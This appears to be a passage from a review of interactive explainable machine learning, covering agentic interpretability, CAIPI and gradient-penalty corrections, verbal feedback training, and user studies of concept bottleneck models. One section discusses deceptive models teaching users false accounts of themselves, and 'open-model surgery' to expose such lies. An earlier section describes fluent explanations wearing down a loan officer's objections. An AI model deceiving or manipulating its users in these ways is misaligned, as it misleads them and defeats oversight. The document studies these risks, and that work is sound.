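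Researchers can separate the two kinds of adaptation by keeping one side fixed. Christie and Losey's online study did this, though mainly for convenience. A fuller test would have a person and a machine work together for a month, then pair the person with the original machine and the machine with a new person. If the new person did well, the machine had become easier to understand in general, but if only the original pair did well, they had developed conventions that other people didn't know.

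Conversations also leave nothing for other people to inspect, whereas a feature attribution looks the same to everyone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end of the conversation for the user to check and share.

### A machine that shapes its user

A machine that tracks what its user believes can also change those beliefs for the worse. Suppose a bank's model rejects 20 freelancers, and a loan officer objects to 10 of the rejections. After six months of fluent explanations, the officer objects to only two of another 20. Agreement has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. The officer may have learned something true about freelancers, or may have been worn down. Measuring agreement can't distinguish these possibilities, but checking whether freelancers with similar applications repay their loans might.

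A machine can have this kind of effect without anyone intending it. LIMIT's objective favours signals that change what people do, even when they should carry on as before. In Christie and Losey's example, a driver is going straight ahead while a pedestrian walks along the opposite pavement. An interface trained this way might make the driver slow down or speed up needlessly. They suggest adding the person's actual goal to the objective, but LIMIT would then lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need to know the goal.

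Kim and colleagues concede that a language model's picture of its user may affect the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, but they think it is more dangerous for people to understand too little. In *Agentic Interpretability*, a forum post about the proposal, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) present it as a defence against *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence by leaving more and more decisions to AI. They argue that someone who doesn't understand a system will end up deferring to it anyway.

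In the comments on the post, one of the co-authors was more cautious. They thought it was clearly good for people to understand AI better, but worried that AI systems with better models of human psychology would be better at deceiving people. They hesitated to recommend such techniques as standard practice until there were better solutions to deception. Since they expected companies to build something similar regardless, they wanted research on how the techniques affect a model's ability and tendency to deceive.

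Another participant asked how anyone would do this in practice, and could think of little beyond getting an AI to build a rich model of itself and connect it to the text it produces. They first wrote that this should wait for a thought-out plan, but then decided this was too cautious and that some experimentation was necessary.

### A teacher that deceives

The proposal depends on the model cooperating. A deceptive model could teach its user a false account of itself, and an account tailored to what the user already believes would be especially convincing. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for deceptive models, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as checking a model for hidden goals. In 2025 they thought that most advanced models did not consistently deceive people in severe or overt ways, and they wanted to catch up in understanding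 the models while this was still true.

They also suggest *open-model surgery*, a way to question a model that might be lying. Researchers would switch off connections inside the model or strengthen some of its internal signals while asking it to explain what had changed. They compare this to brain surgery in which patients stay awake and talk so that surgeons can find out which areas matter. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with whatever the intervention revealed. Even without surgery, a long conversation would give it many chances to contradict itself.

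Surgery can expose a lie only if researchers understand the model's internals well enough to recognise a contradiction. The co-author who commented on the forum post doubted that the method's strength was dealing with deceptive systems, and saw more immediate value in its simplest part. They wrote that careful prompting had often solved problems in internal experiments without more elaborate tools, so researchers should at least ask a model what it is doing before trying anything else. Better communication could also help people work with weaker, trusted models that supervise stronger ones.

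Another approach takes the explanation from a different system. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from the model's internal values. One part of the assistant compresses those values into a limited message, and the assistant must predict the behaviour from that message. The assistant never relies on the model's own account of itself, and researchers can check each prediction against what the model does.

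## Do corrected explanations improve a model more than labels do?

Three of the four views require people to look at a machine's reasons, which takes longer than labelling. The extra time is worthwhile only if a corrected reason teaches the model something that a label can't, or teaches it faster. Teso and colleagues write that a handful of explanations are often worth many labels. Whether they are right depends partly on how the training procedure uses a correction. Most methods turn it into either new training examples or a penalty for using the wrong part of the input.

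### Making examples out of a correction

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, chose to make new examples. Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations to active learning and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled examples.
2. Pick an unlabelled example, typically one that the classifier is uncertain about.
3. Predict its label, and use LIME to find the few parts of the example that influenced the prediction most.
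4. Show the person the example, the prediction and the influential parts. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If it is right but some of the highlighted parts are irrelevant, they mark those parts.
5. For each marked part, make c copies of the example in which that part has a different value, such as a random one. Every copy keeps the original label.
6. Add the example and its copies to the labelled set, and start again.

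Ordinary active learning can't correct a classifier that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The person's label only confirms the prediction, so the classifier keeps using the wrong part of the input.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes shoes from shirts using two quantities, h and p. The value of h is 1 for a shoe's shape and −1 for a shirt's. The value of p is the shade of a small patch in the corner of the picture, from 1 for white to −1 for black. In the training pictures, every shoe happens to have a white patch and every shirt a black one. The classifier computes a·h + b·p and outputs "shoe" if the total is positive. Its weights, a and b, are the smallest (lowest a² + b²) that give every shoe a total of at least 1 and every shirt at most −1.

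Training on these pictures produces a = b = 0.5. The classifier gets every training picture right, but a shoe with a black patch would score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is a tie.

Now a person looks at a correctly classified shoe, sees that the patch influenced the answer and marks the patch as irrelevant. With c = 3, CAIPI makes three copies in which the patch is light grey (p = 0.5), dark grey (−0.5) and black (−1), and labels them all "shoe". The current weights give the copies totals of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, all below the required 1. The smallest weights that raise every total to 1 are a = 1 and b = 0, so the retrained classifier ignores the patch.

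A real photograph of a shoe with a black patch would have worked as well, but the source never supplies one, just as it never supplies a horse without a watermark in the watermark example. The method works only if the label stays true when the marked part is changed. If the person marks a part that matters to the label, the altered copies train the classifier to ignore it.

Corrections can also be hard to give at the start of training. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that a classifier's explanations can be arbitrarily bad at that stage. Bad explanations give people plenty to correct, but may also draw their attention to irrelevant parts of the example.

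### Making a penalty out of a correction

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data alone and change what training minimises:

L = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, added up over all examples and classes. For each class, y is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the model gives to that class.

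The second term contains the person's correction, added up over all examples and all parts of the input. A is 1 for each part the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. The derivative is the *input gradient*, which measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if a part of the input changed slightly. Because the gradient is multiplied by A, this term penalises the model only for being sensitive to the marked parts.

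The third term penalizes large model weights θ, a common way to prevent overfitting. It doesn't depend on the person's marks.

Suppose the shoe classifier converts its total t into a probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). For a training shoe, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both give a total of 1 and a probability of 73 per cent, so the prediction error is 0.31 for both. The gradient for the patch is b(1 − 2P), which is −0.23 for the first pair of weights and 0 for the second. If the person has marked the patch and λ₁ is 5, the first pair incurs an extra penalty of 0.27 and the second incurs none. The correction therefore favours the classifier that ignores the patch, although both fit the labels equally well.

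Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in relevant places instead, but decided against it because a model that is confident in its answer should often have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. They penalized large gradients in places marked irrelevant rather than forbidding them because people's marks can be imprecise.

Engineers normally choose a number like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contains the same confound. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but if λ₁ is far too high, the model stops learning the labels.

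The penalty needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. CAIPI works with any classifier, although every correction makes its training set larger.

### Tests with planted confounds

Researchers first tested these methods on data to which they had added a confound. Ross and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put a small grey patch in one corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network normally scored 96 per cent on test pictures, but the patches cut this to 55 per cent. When the researchers marked the patch as irrelevant in every training picture, the score returned to normal.

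Teso and Kersting put the same kind of patch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories, and compared CAIPI's copies with the gradient penalty:

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

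Most of the benefit came from the first copy. Training accuracy fell as accuracy on the test pictures rose, because the corrected networks no longer used a shortcut that worked in training. An engineer with only confounded data would have concluded that the corrections had made the networks worse.

These tests favour corrections by design. The patch reveals the answer in every training picture, so more labels from the same source could not have helped. The researchers also corrected every picture perfectly, which no person would do for tens of thousands of pictures.

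Another test by Ross and colleagues better shows how many corrections a model needs. They generated tiny coloured pictures that a network could sort by either of two rules, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels in the top row. Every picture satisfied both rules or neither, and the network always learned the corner rule. To make it switch to the top-row rule, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, or 5 per cent of the data. Only 50 marked pictures were needed when every small batch of training data included some of them.

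Corrections work only if the model can represent what the person wants. Teso and Kersting used the same coloured pictures to test two versions of a linear classifier. One version favours rules with few non-zero weights, and CAIPI's copies moved it clearly towards whichever rule the researchers chose. The other tends to spread its weight over many features, and the copies had little effect on it.

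They also tried CAIPI on messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. Corrections steadily improved the classifier's explanations, as measured against a list of relevant words. An automatic procedure selected the list, so the test doesn't show that people would agree with the explanations.

Later researchers compared more methods on shared benchmarks. In 2022, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* found that every method it compared improved both accuracy and explanations, but that results varied markedly between tasks.

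### Ignoring the colour but not the object

Marking pixels works for a patch in the corner because the patch and the digit are in different places, but a confound can also be a property of the object itself. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on digits whose colour matched the correct answer. It classified every training picture correctly but only 23 per cent of the test pictures, where the colours no longer matched. A heat map of its attention highlighted the digit, which was the correct region, so it did not reveal the confound.

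A mask can mark pixels as irrelevant, but not a single property of those pixels, such as their colour. If the person marks the digit's pixels, the network has to ignore the digit's shape as well as its colour. If they mark only the background, the network can still use the digit's colour.

Stammer and colleagues' solution is a two-part model that works like the concept-based loan models. It first turns a picture into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour, and then predicts the class from the table. An explanation scores each cell by its contribution to the prediction, and the person corrects cells instead of pixels. The penalty applies to the table much as Ross and colleagues' penalty applies to the picture. A correction can apply to one picture, to a whole class or to all pictures, as in "never use the colour grey".

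To test this, Stammer and colleagues made a set of computer-generated scenes called CLEVR-Hans3. For example, every scene in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. A version with seven classes has more complicated rules. The researchers compared pixel corrections to an ordinary image network with concept corrections to the two-part model:

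| Model and correction | Three classes, before and after | Seven classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, pixel masks | 70.3% → 70.8% | 84.5% → 89.3% |
| Two-part model, concept corrections | 81.7% → 91.3% | 91.0% → 95.0% |

Pixel masks made almost no difference on three classes, even though the heat maps afterwards highlighted the right objects. The masks did help on seven classes, so marking places in an image can sometimes be useful when the confound is a property.

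The two-part model was already about 11 points ahead on three classes before anyone corrected it, probably because the table made properties such as material easier to use. That advantage depended on extra labelled data, because the part that fills in the table had learned from scenes with labelled objects. The simulated person also supplied the complete rule for each class. Someone who knew the rules that precisely could have written a short program to apply them to the table instead of training a classifier.

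A more realistic correction is the single instruction that grey never matters. It raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53 to 84 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent, which is within the margins of error. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, the other two must have lost an average of about 13 points. One of them had its own confound, a small sphere that was always metal in training, and the model may have relied more on that sphere once it could no longer use grey.

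### Correcting a gender classifier

Photographs of people contain confounds that nobody added on purpose. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label the person in a photograph as male or female. Models often rely on the background or on stereotypes in this task. The researchers used 1,830 photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection with exact outlines of the people and objects in each picture.

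The outlines stood in for human corrections, with everything outside the person counting as irrelevant. The researchers tried CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two. For CAIPI, they made copies with distorted backgrounds, for example by inverting the colours. They also varied the number of copies, the way of explaining predictions, and whether the corrected pictures were ones the network was unsure about or ones it got right with high confidence. This made 22 corrected versions, of which the table shows four:

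| Version | Accuracy | Overlap of explanation with person | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.6% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| CAIPI, unsure pictures, one copy | 75.4% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| CAIPI, confident pictures, five copies | 66.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Penalty, confident pictures | 72.4% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Both methods, confident pictures, one copy | 74.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Corrections usually made the network focus more on the person, but 20 of the 22 corrected versions were less accurate than the uncorrected network. The largest loss was nearly 12 percentage points, and the largest gain was 0.8 points, or about two pictures in a test set of 257. The version whose explanations overlapped most with the person lost 8.5 points of accuracy.

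The results may be so much worse than on the digits for at least two reasons. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so any link between background and gender probably held in both, and using it would have raised the score. In the planted tests, the researchers had broken this kind of link. The distorted backgrounds may also have lowered accuracy, since CAIPI was always most accurate with a single copy.

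Satriani and colleagues conclude that corrections can make the classifier fairer, because its mistakes were split more evenly between men and women. Women made up 53.8 per cent of the misclassified people without corrections and 52.0 per cent in the version with the best overlap. But on 257 pictures, that means errors rose for both groups, from about 35 women and 30 men to about 45 women and 42 men. In another version, women's share fell to 48.7 per cent although the network relied on the background more than before, so a more even split doesn't prove that its predictions were better grounded.

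The outlines also include people's clothes, so a network that associates dresses with women can satisfy the correction completely. Fixing that association would require correcting the concept the network uses instead of the part of the image it uses.

Explanations always improved more when the corrected pictures were ones the network had classified correctly with high confidence. This goes against the usual advice in active learning about which examples to show people, but it makes sense for corrections, because a wrong reason is hardest to notice from labels when the answer is confident and correct. For the gradient penalty, the formula may be another reason. With two classes, b(1 − 2P) shrinks to zero as P approaches 0.5, so marking a picture that the model is completely unsure about has almost no effect.

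### Evidence from real people

All the results so far come from automatic corrections. The best evidence from real people is still the EluciDebug study, in which adjusting words saved people effort, but labels did better when there were enough of them.

Teso and Kersting did include people in their work on CAIPI, but only to observe a classifier, not to correct it. They showed 17 students three series of lessons in which a classifier learned to recognise a simple pattern, with identical predictions in all three. Six students believed that the classifier had learned the correct rule when they saw only predictions, eleven when they also saw explanations that came to match the rule, and two when the explanations never matched it. This suggests that explanations help people tell which classifiers need correcting.

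A much larger study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), had 713 people correct the position of a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. Their corrections were generally good, but the classifier was fictitious, so no model learned from them.

Even when a person's corrections are used in training, a better model doesn't prove that the corrections were responsible. Methods like CAIPI add altered pictures, and more varied data can help whatever the person chose. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a useful control, a "random teacher" that decides by chance which of the method's altered pictures to add to the training data. In most of the experiments, the teacher is instead a second network trained on data without the confound. In some,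 it is a person who sees each pair of pictures and keeps or discards the altered one. If the person's choices help more than random ones, the extra benefit comes from their judgment.

### Corrections in words

With a language model, people can write a correction in ordinary sentences. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange the ways of training on such feedback by how much of the wording they keep:

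- Some methods train the model on the question, the critique and the revised answer together, which keeps the whole critique.
- Others use critiques to choose which of the model's answers to keep as training examples.
- In *process supervision*, people judge each step of a written solution, and training uses only a score for each step.
- Preference training keeps only which of two answers was better.

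A correction that a user types into a chat changes the model only if its developers later train on the exchange.

In process supervision, a person judges each of the model's stated reasons, which makes it the closest equivalent to marking the wrong part of an explanation. Tayal and colleagues report that it works substantially better than judging only the final answer, since a low score on one step shows where the solution went wrong. It is expensive, and hard to use when nobody can tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

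Keeping the words of the feedback can also help. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a setting where critiques are available during training, but users want a good answer on the first attempt. When the researchers simply rewarded a model for good answers before and after a critique, it got better at revising, but its first answers were generally no better than with ordinary training.

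They tried two ways to improve the first answer. In one, the model answers a question, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the revised answer to the original question, without the critique, if the revision scored better than the average first attempt, and less likely if it scored worse. The difference between the two scores sets the weight of the adjustment. If a quarter of first attempts are correct, for example, a correct revision has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If revisions were compared with each other instead, the model would learn nothing when all of them were correct, because each would have a weight of zero.

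The other way is to train the model to predict the critique of its own answer. The model can then learn even when every answer is wrong and the reward is always zero.

Both ways beat training on rewards alone:

| Task | Rewards only | Learning the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Finding the shortest path | 39% | 83% | 91% |
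| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 53% | 55% | 57% |

Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, which is much like comparing an explanation with a label. The model that learned from revisions did worse with this sentence than with the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) similarly reports that, on eight reasoning tasks, a method that learns from both first answers and critique-guided revisions did better than methods that use only numerical feedback.

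The critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments came from a language model about 30 times the size of the one being trained. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the larger model's knowledge, and a person's critiques might be less thorough or less consistent.

Several projects do use people's words. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 people wrote feedback on a model's answers or edited the answers to match it. The editors came from separate groups, so they had to rely on the written feedback to know what was wrong. The researchers used the results to train one model to write feedback and another to edit. These two models improve answers while someone is using the system, so the model that wrote the original answer doesn't have to change.

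Ordinary users also correct models without meaning to teach them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method in which a model revises its answer based on the user's next message, and the revision becomes training data. The researchers found no open dataset of real people correcting complex reasoning, so for mathematics they simulated users with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". They located the errors using people's judgments of individual steps.

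*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on follow-up messages, which are a sparse and noisy source of feedback. About 86 per cent of the messages that were neither positive nor negative were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Tayal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when feedback in words lets a model learn from fewer examples. They also warn that a model trained to act on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones.

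### When a correction repays the effort

Corrected explanations have the clearest advantage over labels when the labels are accurate but the data is misleading. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. More records from the same hospitals would have repeated the pattern, but a doctor who saw the model's explanation could have objected at once.

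When labels alone would eventually work, the better choice is whichever takes less time. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests with coloured pictures, the network needed almost 10,000 labelled pictures to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but fewer than 100 when marks directed it to the corners. Labelling and marking a picture could therefore take up to about 100 times as long as labelling it alone and still save time. But when the marks ruled out the corners, the network had to learn the harder rule. With few examples it then did worse than with no marks, so even a correct explanation can increase the amount of data a model needs.

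A correction is also more useful when it covers many cases. Suppose a label takes 5 seconds, marking a region takes 20 seconds and writing a general rule takes 10 minutes. The rule takes as long as 30 marked regions or 120 labels. It would save time for a confound that affects thousands of pictures, provided that the model already has the concept the rule uses. If someone first has to label thousands of objects to teach the model what "grey" means, the rule may take more time than it saves.

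If the shortcut will keep working wherever people use the model, correcting it may only lower the model's accuracy, as it probably did in the gender study. The correction can still be worthwhile when the model's reasons matter in themselves, for example because relying on stereotypes is unfair.

Few experiments measure whether corrections are worth the time they take. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews this evidence for programs that outline objects in images, such as organs in medical scans. A person's correction can fix the current outline without making the program better at the next one, and the review finds that several well-known studies show only that corrections fix the current outline. To show that corrections also improve the program, researchers would have to give one group of people time to correct outlines and another group the same time to label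 images, then compare the resulting models on new images.

People can sometimes avoid most of the work of correcting explanations by choosing between finished models. Ross and colleagues trained one network, then trained a second with an automatic penalty for relying on the inputs the first had used most, so it had to find different reasons. On the digits with grey patches, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, although nobody had marked the patches. A person would only have to look at a few explanations from each network and pick the network that relied on the digits rather than the patches.

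## Can people correct a machine's concepts reliably?

Choosing between two finished networks takes a person little effort, but most of the other methods require corrections. People, unlike the programs that stood in for them, can overlook an error, change something that was right, or not bother. Concept bottleneck models are well suited to measuring how often this happens because correcting them is about as easy as correction can be. The person reads a short list of named concepts and clicks on any that look wrong.

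### How an intervention works

A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts, like the loan model that first decided whether an applicant was a professional. The *concept encoder* g turns an input x into a list of concept values g(x), and the *predictor* f turns that list into an answer, so the model's output is f(g(x)). In an *intervention*, a person replaces some of the values in g(x) with their own. The new answer is f(c̃), where c̃ is the edited list, so it depends on x only through the values the person left alone.

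Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built such a model to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. It uses six concepts, including a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured chest. Each concept has a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). The predictor multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability using the same formula as the shoe classifier.

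Suppose only three concepts matter, with weights of 2 for a striped chest, 1 for a white throat and −1 for a warm-coloured chest, and that a positive total means Savannah. The encoder fails to detect the stripes on a Savannah sparrow and outputs values of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The total is −1.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.6, so the model puts the probability of a Savannah sparrow at 35 per cent and classifies the bird as a Le Conte's. A person who can see the stripes clicks on "striped chest", which sets its value to 1. The total becomes 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.6, and the probability rises to 93 per cent.

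That click changes one answer. Like a correction typed into a chat, it teaches the model nothing unless the developers later train on it.

The encoder and the predictor can learn from different data. Bogani and colleagues trained their encoder with 28,470 concept labels for photographs of other species, while the predictor needed only 51 photographs of the two sparrows.

### Corrections that are never wrong

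Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, reported that accuracy rose when a program replaced wrong concept values with true ones. Many later papers test interventions in the same way, and some call them human interventions.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use ordinary sentences as the bottleneck. One model describes a photograph in words, and a second classifies it from the description alone. To simulate a correction, the researchers added one phrase to each description, the one that counted most towards the photograph's true class. They tested this on the 20 classes that the classifier got wrong most often in each of three collections:

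| Collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The gains of 12 to 14 points show that the classifier responds to its descriptions. They are little evidence of whether people can correct its concepts reliably, because choosing the phrase required already knowing the right answer, and a person who knew it would not need the classifier.

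Correcting a model's concepts can introduce new errors even when the corrections are accurate. In a simulation on the full set of bird test photographs, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the values of every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. The change fixed 61 per cent of the model's errors but made about 10 per cent of its correct answers wrong.

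Both bird tests used CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB labels concepts by species rather than by photograph, so a bird photographed from behind may still be labelled "striped breast". A simulation that takes its corrections from these labels can mark stripes as present when nobody could see them in the photograph.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ask what happens when the corrector makes mistakes. They generated pictures of robots of two fictional types, which differ in body parts such as the shape of their feet. Since they wrote the rule that assigns the types, they knew every true concept. Before any correction, the concept bottleneck model was 84.5 per cent accurate. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88 per cent. Three correctors then revised the concepts, starting with those most likely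 to change the answer:

| Corrector | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it checked only one concept. Further checks undid part of the gain, presumably because the encoder already had most of the remaining concepts right and a fifth of the expert's answers were wrong. With more than one check, the expert no longer beat the ordinary network.

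The language model was also right about 80 per cent of the time, yet it left the robot classifier slightly worse than before. Its mistakes were mostly about whether a robot had knees, which needed correcting most often because the encoder could only guess at it. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, their effects on the classifier swapped too. A corrector's usefulness thus depends less on average accuracy than on being right where the encoder is wrong.

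People cannot correct some errors because the concept they need is not on the list. In another test, the list included only the types of foot that had appeared in the training pictures, and 40 per cent of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept set to its true value, the model was right on 92 per cent of the robots with familiar feet and 77 per cent of the rest. Someone looking at one of these other robots can see that its feet are pointy, but cannot tell the model because the list has no option for pointy feet.

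Correcting a model's concepts to their true values can also make it much less accurate. When software had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting every concept cut accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. This happened because the predictor relied on extra information in the encoder's exact values, a problem called concept leakage.

### Sparrows and suspicious emails

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test with people so far. Their two studies had 705 participants, all native English speakers in the UK, who made 6,959 judgements. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told the two sparrows apart.

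The researchers chose these tasks to be opposites in how familiar the subject is and how subjective the concepts are. Most people have dealt with suspicious emails, but the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion. Anyone can look for a striped chest on a sparrow, even though few people know the two species.

Each participant had one of four levels of support. Some had none, some saw the model's answer, some saw its answer and its six concepts, and some could also switch those concepts on or off and watch the answer change. Everyone classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people at each level won a £5 bonus.

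| Support | Emails, correct answers | Birds, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none. On birds, the two groups that saw concepts did reliably better than people working alone, but the group that saw only the model's answer did not. The three supported groups did not differ reliably from each other in either study. The model was right on 80 per cent of the items by design. People with the fullest support improved on that by only about three points, and people who saw only the model's answers about birds did slightly worse than if they had copied them.

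Concepts helped some people notice the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who also saw fixed concepts.

People used the editing controls roughly as intended, changing wrong concepts more often than correct ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. On emails, they changed 22 per cent of the concepts that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9 per cent of those that agreed. On birds, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent. About a third of those who could edit never did (31 of 87 people on emails and 30 of 86 on birds).

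Editing made much more difference in the bird task than in the email task. On birds, people were right in 88 per cent of the trials in which they edited something and 79 per cent of those in which they didn't. On emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent.

This may be because most of the values on display were already right, so even a low rate of mistaken edits could outweigh the useful ones. Each participant saw 60 concept values, six for each of ten items, and people made an average of 6.9 edits on emails and 9.6 on birds. If nobody edited the same concept twice, these averages and the editing rates imply that roughly 11 of the 60 email values and 24 of the 60 bird values were wrong. The average person would then have corrected two or three email concepts and made four wrong, but corrected eight bird concepts and made two wrong. These counts treat any edit that disagreed with the dataset's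 label as a mistake, although with a concept like "operational tone", the participant may have had good reason to disagree.

### Did editing cause the better answers?

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited, the editing group's accuracy on birds rose from 83 to 86 per cent. People who saw only the model's answer were 79 per cent accurate, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The researchers acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because excluding non-editors on emails brought no comparable gain.

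That reply is only partly convincing. Effort may help more with birds than with emails, because looking harder settles only the questions about birds. The comparison is also biased, since the group that saw only the answer kept its least motivated members. Even a comparison within one person's ten trials could be biased, because people may have edited the photographs they could read best. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to check every concept before answering.

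In the bird study, the researchers excluded 38 per cent of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and these failures were far more common among people with no support. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study underestimates how much the model helped.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models are most likely to help under three conditions:

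1. People are unsure of the answer. Someone who feels confident about an email has little reason to study the model's concepts.
2. The concepts are easy to recognise and leave little room for opinion.
3. People actually use the controls.

The conditions are sensible, but the studies can't show how much each of the first two contributes. The bird task was less familiar than the email task and used clearer concepts, so either difference could explain the results. Testing an unfamiliar task with vague concepts would help separate the two effects.

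The researchers also made the concepts in the bird task easier to correct than usual. They used only photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and checked the concept labels by hand. Real photographs often don't show every concept clearly, and a task with 200 species would need a much longer list of concepts.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Two earlier experiments found less benefit from editing and give some clues about what people do when they edit. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) first worked with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. A model that was right on seven of the ten gave a second opinion, along with clinical concepts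 such as "plaque" and "scale". Everyone could change the concepts with sliders, and half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image each concept was based on.

Seven of the 12 participants made 93 edits between them. They diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

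The model was right 70 per cent of the time. Clinicians agreed with it 82 per cent of the time when they edited nothing, and with its original answer 66 per cent of the time when they made edits. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing brings people's trust into line with the model's accuracy. But people probably edit when they already doubt the answer, which would produce the same pattern. And agreeing with a model at the right rate is useful only if the answers people reject are the wrong ones.

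In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice on each move. Half had a model that recommended the best move 98.9 per cent of the time on test data. The other half had one that did so 81.3 per cent of the time, because the researchers had trained it partly on cards of a different design. The models' concepts were simple facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and were 99.8 and 96.4 per cent accurate, respectively. Some players saw only the advice, some also saw the concepts, and some could edit them.

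Seeing the concepts made players more likely to follow the advice and more likely to be right:

| Model and display | Agreed with model | Played the best move |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, advice only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| More accurate, advice and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate, advice only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate, advice and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Editing raised agreement further. On moves where players edited something, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 77 per cent of the time and with its final suggestion 83 per cent of the time. But players who edited were not reliably more accurate than those who could have edited and didn't. They seemed to do better with the less accurate model and slightly worse with the more accurate one, perhaps because the latter left little to correct. Furby and colleagues use the term over-trust for players following the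 model more often without playing any better.

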